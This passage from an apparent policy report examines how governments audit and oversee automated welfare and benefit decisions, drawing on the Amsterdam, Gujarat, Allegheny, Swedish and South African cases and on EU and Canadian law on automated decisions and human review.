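Amsterdam readily released its code and several versions of its model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests and the city ran them. For each group, the city returned the numbers of people the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, missed, and correctly left unflagged. The eight groupings were gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood and part-time parenthood. The results covered the training and test data, the trial on old applications and the live pilot, for the model before and after reweighting.

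With these totals, the journalists could calculate the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam. The totals also showed that the project, which the consulting firm Deloitte had approved, was biased against parents.

Totals protect privacy, but they don't show how characteristics overlap. If the model wrongly flagged 100 people, of whom 50 were women and 50 were not Dutch, anywhere from 0 to 50 of them could be non-Dutch women. An auditor who suspects that a model is unfair to migrant women has to ask for totals for that group, and the agency may refuse if the group is so small that its totals could identify someone.

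The journalists acknowledged that the city could have sent them incorrect or invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched what the city had written in unpublished internal reports. They were more worried that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same. If training cases had ended up in the test set, the model would have looked better than it was. The city could have avoided the problem by storing a list of the cases in each set.

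An agency could make this arrangement depend less on trust. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to its records before it sees the tests, which would prevent it from altering the records to suit the results. A local audit office could then rerun a random selection of the tests on the original records. Remote attestation could show that the agency had run the agreed code, but not that the records were true.

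Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception. Lighthouse Reports suggests that remote access could become a template for auditing public systems. It probably could where the agency wants to cooperate, as Amsterdam did, but elsewhere the journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material.

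### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Half kept the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

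Under the existing system, 29 per cent of the auditors' reports falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false passes by 80 per cent, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, and they caution that other industries may differ. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness, which depends on a choice of definition. But rerunning a program costs much less than sending engineers to a factory, so rechecking could be more practical for software. A government could have its audit office assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, rather than let each department hire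 a consultant to examine its own system.

Auditors who were not hired by the agency need a different kind of protection. Lighthouse Reports could use records that Rotterdam had released by accident partly because European data protection law has exemptions for journalism. A welfare charity with the same records might have had to delete them without reading them. Brundage and colleagues call for legal "safe harbors" for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. These should also cover people who test public systems without the agency's permission, because an agency with something to hide is unlikely to grant permission.

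### Standards and registers for auditors

Technical standards for managing AI have progressed faster than those for testing it. A European standard on quality management, EN 18286, has had legal force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). An organisation that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the standard covers an organisation's procedures, so an organisation can follow it and still produce a biased model.

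In July 2026 the European standards on bias, datasets, logging and human oversight were still drafts, as was an international series on testing AI, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). To speed up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. While these standards remain drafts, an auditor who wants to measure bias in a benefit system has to choose the method and defend it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what their designers intend.

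An international standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems appeared in 2025, but few places regulate AI auditors by law. Virginia has ordered recommendations on licensing them, and Illinois now requires developers of the most capable models to commission outside audits every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California will open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bar unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines these as assessments of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A software trade association objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

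The California law bars auditors from taking work where they have a conflict of interest and from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited organisation for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

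People who sell audits also want rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary on the White House's accord with AI companies, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The author has a commercial interest, but Gujarat had this problem. Plants there often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Gujarat's auditors needed qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. Those rules resemble the rules of a professional register, yet false reports were common until someone other than the plants chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

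## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once someone rechecked their readings, but few agencies recheck the officials who review a program's output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the University of Michigan researcher Ben Green (2021) found 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts that call for such review. They assume that an official will notice bad advice and make a better decision. Human review seems an obvious safeguard after MiDAS, which made fraud findings that nobody checked.

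An official can fail in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If the program uses earnings of $700 and our claimant's payslips show $300, an official with this bias approves the lower benefit anyway. An official may also overlook a problem because the program raised no alert. Green cites police in London who judged matches from a facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. Some people have the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice because they have seen the machine make mistakes. Selective adherence means being more willing to follow advice when it fits a stereotype.

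### Experiments with faulty or biased advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

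The third experiment tested about 1,300 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The null result on automation bias means only that officials were not found to trust an algorithm more than an expert, and they may still trust both too much.

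In a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers would correct discriminatory advice. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

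Participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often, and neither very often. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice influenced each choice only slightly, but in the same direction, which was enough to change which group they favoured. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory one.

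The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but its payments encouraged participants to accept biased advice. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either model. Officials who review benefit claims have different incentives, though a savings target could have a similar effect.

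Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored the gender balance of the candidates they considered, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand scored 0.813, but those who searched by hand after looking at the recommendations got the fairest results.

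### Overrides in real offices

Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest scores are labelled "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. This created a test that researchers could not ethically have arranged. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones.

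Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports labelled mandatory, but also 57 per cent of those given that label in error. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound. More than half of the investigated families whose true score was higher later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

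The staff had heard the phone call and could look up the family's correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so new staff might do worse. Correcting individual cases did not repair the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff might have detected the fault in the program if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score, covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to visit. Someone read the allegation aloud and then looked up the score, which the computer displayed for a random half of households. Children in those households later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams ordered no more investigations overall. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05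 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

The teams did not simply investigate the families with high scores. The score summarised a family's past but left out the new allegation, and the meeting notes suggest that having the score freed workers to consider what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score did better than the score alone would have, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow the county to leave the decision to a program.

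Caseworkers at Sweden's employment service did worse than the program they could overrule. The program predicts which jobseekers will find work unaided and recommends extra help for the others. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers, whom the booking system assigned more or less at random. To test how well caseworkers identified people who needed no help, it measured the share of those left to search alone who found jobs. That share was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the program. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat the program, even though it was right just 68 per cent of the time. Departures from its recommendations also reduced employment overall.

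Rambjer thinks poor prediction explains only part of this, because caseworkers also pursued other aims. For example, they had to consider jobseekers' wishes. They also gave more help to people born in Sweden, whom the program had recommended for help less often than their job prospects justified. That corrected a bias, but employment among the Swedish-born fell.

The Colorado and Swedish findings are compatible, because a program can improve its users' decisions and still do better on its own. The Colorado trial compared people who had a score with people who did not, while Rambjer compared people who had a recommendation with the recommendation alone.

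Officials may also use a score in ways its designers did not intend. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of discussions among caseworkers and found that the caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. In Arni and Körtner (2026), *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, employment caseworkers received predictions meant to direct their effort towards people at risk of long unemployment, and changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way. According to the studies Green cites, American judges often override advice to release defendants before trial, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

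### Green's argument

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell good advice from bad.
3. Overseers cannot do this reliably, even when they have training, explanations and the freedom to disagree.
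4. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it reassures the public, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.
5. When the tool harms someone, the blame falls on the official who handled the case rather than on the leaders who chose the tool.

He supports the third step by arguing that agencies buy a prediction system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

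The usual reply to Green is that reviewers do not need to predict better than the system if they have information it lacks. The Colorado teams knew the allegation, and our claimant's caseworker can read her payslips. Cermeno Leon and Ferreira (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found a similar advantage among managers at a Peruvian enforcement agency. Productivity fell when software took over assigning cases, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. This reply answers Green only where the reviewer has information beyond the figures the program uses.

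Green's best example for the fourth step is *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion is not the protection the court assumed.

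For the fifth, he describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. One case cannot show how often officials blame staff for a system's errors, but they have a clear incentive to do so.

The third step is too sweeping, since the Allegheny staff did catch many errors, and Green himself mentions that study as an exception. The exception does not undermine his remedy. Before an agency adopts a tool, he wants it to publish evidence that the tool suits the decision and that its staff can oversee it, and to obtain public approval. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence he asks for. He also argues that some tools would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, an objection that redesigning the review cannot address.

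### What two minutes allows

Suppose an official has two minutes for each file. Opening it, reading the recommendation and recording a decision take 30 seconds, which leaves 90 seconds for checking. At 240 words a minute, she can read 360 words in that time, less than a page of medical evidence. Or, if comparing a figure with its source document takes 30 seconds, she can check three figures.

The Swedish program used 26 inputs, so checking all of them would take 13 minutes. In Allegheny, where a case can involve hundreds of data elements, the reviewer would have less than half a second for each.

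The official reviews 210 files in a seven-hour day. If 5 per cent of them contain one wrong input out of 26, ten or eleven files are faulty. Checking three inputs at random in every file would find about one of those errors. An experienced official would choose which inputs to check better than at random, but she would still miss most of the errors.

In the same seven hours, she could check every input in 31 randomly chosen files. She would find one or two errors, so the claimants would be no worse off on average, and the agency would learn its error rate. But no one would check the other 179 files, and the agency would have to admit that a program had decided them.

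De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. None of the field studies above varied the time allowed per file, so it is unclear how much a minimum review time would help. The agency is responsible for reviewers' workload. The EU's AI Act requires a system's developer to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the organisation using the system controls many of the causes.

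### Redesigning the review

An agency can ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see the advice. Green calls this promising and cites experiments in which it helped. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiment, people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who saw none, although both groups were equally accurate.

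Accuracy can stay the same despite such a change. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are fraudulent. One official catches 35 of the frauds and wrongly accuses 10 honest people, and another catches 40 and wrongly accuses 15. Both are right about 75 claims, but the second accuses five more honest people. Deciding first should help officials keep their own standard of evidence, but it uses some of the time the program was meant to save.

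Researchers can directly measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, either too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the mark "human" or "AI". Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the experiment, which used working teachers in Greece, tested the reassurance that "a human will check its work".

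An agency could do the same by adding altered copies of old files to the queue and removing them before anyone acts on them. It would need a fair number of them, because an official who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Small tests are therefore better for judging the review process as a whole than for ranking staff.

Many agencies make it harder to disagree with a program than to agree with it. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. In Sweden, caseworkers had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job search assistance, and needed a committee's approval to give it to someone the program had not recommended. Written reasons are useful, and Rambjer used them to test whether caseworkers' predictions were right. But if only disagreement requires a form, a tired official will tend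 to agree. Asking for a one-sentence reason for a random sample of agreements would reduce that imbalance.

Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in advice even when it was wrong, but *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness helped people make fairer parole decisions. The researchers simulated the advice and the explanations to control the bias, and accept that this limits how far the finding applies to real systems.

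Agencies can also monitor how often officials override the program, but the rate alone can mislead. Some guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing, which could encourage officials to disagree for the sake of it. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and an official overrides 50 at random. The override rate equals the error rate, but she has probably corrected two or three mistakes and made about 47 new ones. To find out whether overrides help, the agency has to recheck a random sample of them and a sample of the decisions officials left alone.

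## What can the affected person find out and challenge?

Rechecking a sample of decisions takes staff time, but claimants have their own reasons to check their decisions and often have the evidence to do it. Suppose the program refuses our claimant's benefit because it treats a tax office figure of $1,400 as her earnings for a fortnight. She earned only $300 in that fortnight, and the other $1,100 was holiday pay for May. She may have to challenge the refusal all the way to court to get the $500 she is due, and automation can block her at each stage, starting with the refusal letter.

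The affected person first has to see the refusal letter, which the program may have posted to an online account she rarely opens. The letter then has to give her a reason she can act on. Software often assembles these letters from stock sentences. If the program used the wrong income figure, a sentence such as "your income is too high" won't show her the mistake. To find it, she needs the figure and its source. The agency may not have kept them, or a supplier may claim that the calculation is a trade secret.

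An internal review will help only if the official can accept her payslips and override the program. A court could order the agency to pay, but a lawyer would cost far more than $500. If she sues anyway, the agency can pay her and end the case before a judge examines the program.

### Citron's technological due process

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, welfare recipients have had a right to a hearing before the state stops their benefits. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation weakens these protections by merging two kinds of government action.

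An agency normally publishes a draft of a general rule and invites comments, then gives each person notice and a hearing when it applies the rule to them. A programmer who misstates a policy in code has in effect made a new rule without public comment, and the people it affects cannot tell from the letters they receive that the rule has changed. In Colorado, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One imposed income limits that no law authorised, which denied medical benefits to patients with breast or cervical cancer.

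Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), US courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Having an expert examine a program may look too expensive in a single case, but Citron points out that it benefits everyone the program affects. If an expert charges $20,000 to examine a program whose fault has cost 4,000 people $500 each, the examination costs $5 a person.

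Citron wants agencies to keep audit trails, publish their code and let the public comment on coded rules. She also wants hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output, and agencies not to automate decisions that need discretion. These remedies work best for rule-based systems, because an expert can point to the line of code that misstates the law, while a trained model may have no such line. Her argument about cost applies to any program, though, and courts should adopt it.

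### Notice and accuracy in three American cases

In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using a formula that it treated as a trade secret. The class action *K.W. v. Armstrong* eventually covered about 4,000 people. The federal courts first stopped the cuts because the state's notices did not explain them. In 2016 the trial judge also found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula because they contained errors or gaps.

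Arkansas gave a similar task to software in 2016. Nurses had used their judgment to set disabled people's hours of home care, but now they entered answers to a questionnaire and a formula set the hours. One woman's care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. A state judge struck down the scheme in 2018 because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting the rule. The litigation also revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The ruling did not depend on that error, so the department could have consulted the public and then lawfully adopted an equally inaccurate formula.

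Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim about notice and a fair hearing, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution required only a rational link between the scores and the district's aims. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

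Judges seem more willing to rule on notice than on accuracy, probably because they don't have to settle a dispute between statisticians to see that a letter explains nothing. Only the Idaho plaintiffs won a ruling that the formula was unreliable. Still, a right to notice can force an agency to disclose the evidence people need to challenge accuracy.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. Public agencies will mostly need the last of these exceptions. Under the first two, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest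 the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards of its own, so a benefit claimant's protection depends heavily on how that law is written.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one body calculate a score and another make the decision. After a lender refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

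The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), closed this gap by holding that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency whose officials almost always follow a score, even if an official signs every refusal. An agency's records of how often officials override the score could therefore become evidence in court. It is less clear that the ruling covers a score that only prompts a check, since a check may not affect someone significantly enough.

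In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU then considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested her credit was very good.

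An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a year of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU instead required the company to explain, in terms easier to understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

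Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The disclosure procedure is a sensible compromise, because a judge can test the claim of secrecy without publishing the formula. But the customer had won an enforceable Austrian judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what she should receive.

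The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of Article 22. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide the safeguards that took effect in February 2026, such as human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records, so they could still cover many disability claims. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which affects when the safeguards apply.

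The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### Three explanations of one refusal

The agency could explain our claimant's refusal by giving her the rule, the main factors, or what would have changed the result.

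| Explanation | What the letter might contain | What she could discover |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 and stops at $1,300 | Whether the rule matches the Act |
| The main factors | The tax office recorded earnings of $1,400 | That the figure is wrong |
| What would have changed the result | She would have received some benefit if her recorded earnings had been below $1,300 | That removing the holiday pay would entitle her to money |

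Knowing the main factors would help her most, because her problem is a wrong input. It would help much less if the rule were unlawful. A Robodebt letter could have truthfully told the warehouse worker that his annual pay was the main factor, and that he would have had no debt if he had earned less that year. He would also have needed to know the rule to discover that the agency had spread his pay over fortnights in which he earned nothing.

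Explaining a risk score is harder. Suppose a model like Amsterdam's gives an applicant a score of 0.60, and scores above 0.56 lead to a check. The agency might tell her that she would have scored 0.54 with one address on file instead of three. That is useful if two of the addresses are mistakes. But having fewer assets might also have brought her below the threshold, and an agency that reports only one such change can choose the one that embarrasses it least. Such an explanation also does not show that having three addresses is a good reason to suspect anyone.

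The CJEU suggested that this kind of explanation could be enough for a credit profile. It seems too little for a refused benefit, and an agency could fit all three into a half-page letter. If publishing a fraud threshold would help people cheat, the agency could give the threshold to a tribunal and still tell the applicant which facts about her it used.

### What Canada disclosed and what applicants needed

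Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications from abroad. The model can find that an applicant meets the eligibility rules, but it cannot refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's published documents about the model with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

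An auditor could use much of what the documents contain. They identify the model as a decision tree, which the department preferred to more complex methods because it was easier to explain. They also describe bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, although many of the supporting records are not public. The department's impact assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a written explanation. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none.

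Applicants had other questions. An officer refused one traveller a transit visa, partly because his assets were "insufficient", although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. A friend posted the wording of the refusal and asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users suggested evidence such as proof that you own property or have leave from your employer. The department had refused visas to a pregnant woman's parents, and she asked whether to apply again because she needed their help when the baby arrived in November. Even if the department later reversed the refusals, her parents might not arrive in time.

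Das and colleagues conclude that the disclosures serve institutions better than applicants. Their evidence supports this, but it does not show that the model made refusals harder to understand. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts were in the groups of discussions specific to these visas, and people with problems are probably more likely to post. A government can be open about its software and still send refusal letters that explain almost nothing. Publishing the whole decision tree would not have told the traveller how much money he needed, because an officer had refused him, and officers do not see the model's rules or its analysis of a file.

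### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, in May 2020 for adults without the means to support themselves. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The social security agency checked each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. It refused anyone whose deposits exceeded the income limit, later set at R624.

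The bank check took no account of why someone had received the money. If a neighbour sent an applicant R700 to buy groceries for her, the program would count it as income and refuse him the grant. If the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Applicants could appeal online within 90 days but could not submit new evidence, so an appeal looked much like running the same program again on the same data.

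Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The checks do not explain the whole drop, because the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 that April. It raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit.

Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them on most points in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He found that:

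- applying only online shut out people without smartphones, internet access or computer skills, while applicants for other grants could get help at an office;
- "income" meant money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the bank check measured the wrong thing;
- the databases were out of date, as both sides accepted, and it was "absurd" to expect applicants to correct the government's own records;
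- the government kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which was not a lawful purpose.

The Treasury argued that a grant this large needed protection against fraud and that no other method could prove income as reliably. Twala agreed that some safeguards were necessary, but held that they must be reasonable and fair. He struck down the database and bank checks, let people apply at the agency's offices and allowed new evidence on appeal. He also ordered plans to fix late payments and to raise the grant and the income limit. He may not have needed to strike down both checks completely. The agency could have kept using them to decide when to ask applicants about a deposit, provided it accepted their answers.

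The government appealed, which suspended the ruling, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The department's lawyer argued that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop if the court changed the checks. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) also reports that the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to assist the court, argued that people refused support they need to survive must get individual reasons they can understand. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded vulnerable people, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*).

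Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

### When individual appeals are not enough

The organisations' lawyer told the appeal court that applicants file a million appeals a month and lose 99 per cent of them. He also cited estimates that the databases may wrongly exclude as many as a third of applicants. Nobody has established how many refusals are wrong, but if one appellant in ten deserved the grant, about 10 per cent of appeals would succeed in a working system, instead of 1 per cent.

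Allowing new evidence would help, but it would also create a lot of work. At ten minutes per appeal, officials would need about 167,000 hours a month to handle a million monthly appeals, or the time of roughly 1,100 full-time staff. Correcting how the program defines "income" would prevent many of those appeals.

An individual appeal works well when the error concerns one person's facts, such as our claimant's holiday pay, but badly when the same error affects many people, because most of them never appeal. Suppose a coding error causes 10,000 people to be wrongly refused payment. If 5 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those win, the appeals correct 400 decisions and leave 9,600 people without their money. In Houston, correcting one teacher's score after a successful appeal could have changed other teachers' scores, because the software calculated them in relation to one another.

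A class action or a case brought in the public interest can challenge the shared rule directly, and it spreads the cost of lawyers and experts. It can also take years. The South African organisations sued in July 2023, and the agency could still use the same checks more than three years later. If a court suspects a serious fault, it could order the agency to pay disputed claims until the court rules, although the agency might never recover money paid to people who turn out not to qualify.

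When one appeal exposes a fault in a program, the agency does not need to wait for a court before reopening other decisions affected by the fault. The audit trail should let staff find every decision made with the same version of the program. Staff could recalculate some of the affected decisions automatically. Where the correct result depends on facts the agency never collected, such as the reason for a deposit, they would have to write to each person and ask.

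## What duties do governments impose on themselves, and are they kept?

When an agency reopens old decisions after an appeal, it repairs harm it has already done. Many governments also try to prevent harm by requiring agencies to assess an automated system before using it, list it publicly or submit it to an audit. How well these duties work depends largely on which systems they cover and whether anyone outside the agency checks compliance.

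### Assessing a system before using it

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, requires federal agencies to assess an automated system's likely effects before using it. This algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk questions include how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the agency could reverse a wrong decision. Each answer earns points, and the percentage of possible points determines which of four impact levels the system receives.

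| Level | Impact score | Expert review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The program may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | At least one source of expert advice | The program may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | At least one source of expert advice | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person must decide |

A level III system also needs approval from the head of the department, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending.

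Good answers about precautions can lower the level. If an agency earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, it may deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. For example, a program that refuses benefit claims and scores 58 per cent is at level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 49 per cent, which puts it at level II and allows it to refuse claims without a person deciding. The agency fills in the questionnaire itself and has an incentive to describe its precautions generously. Consulting claimants and documenting the data probably make a program safer, but they are a poor reason to remove the person who decides.

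Agencies have to publish their assessments, but few are available. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by researchers at Western University, who found published government assessments for 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. The directive may not apply to all 303, so this is not quite a compliance rate.

The EU's AI Act will impose similar duties on public bodies that use "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits or asylum. Before first using such a system, the body must assess its effects on fundamental rights and notify a regulator of the results. It must generally register its use of the system in an EU database, tell affected people about it and, if they ask, explain its role in the decision. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which seems short, since an appeal can easily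 last longer. Legislators have postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

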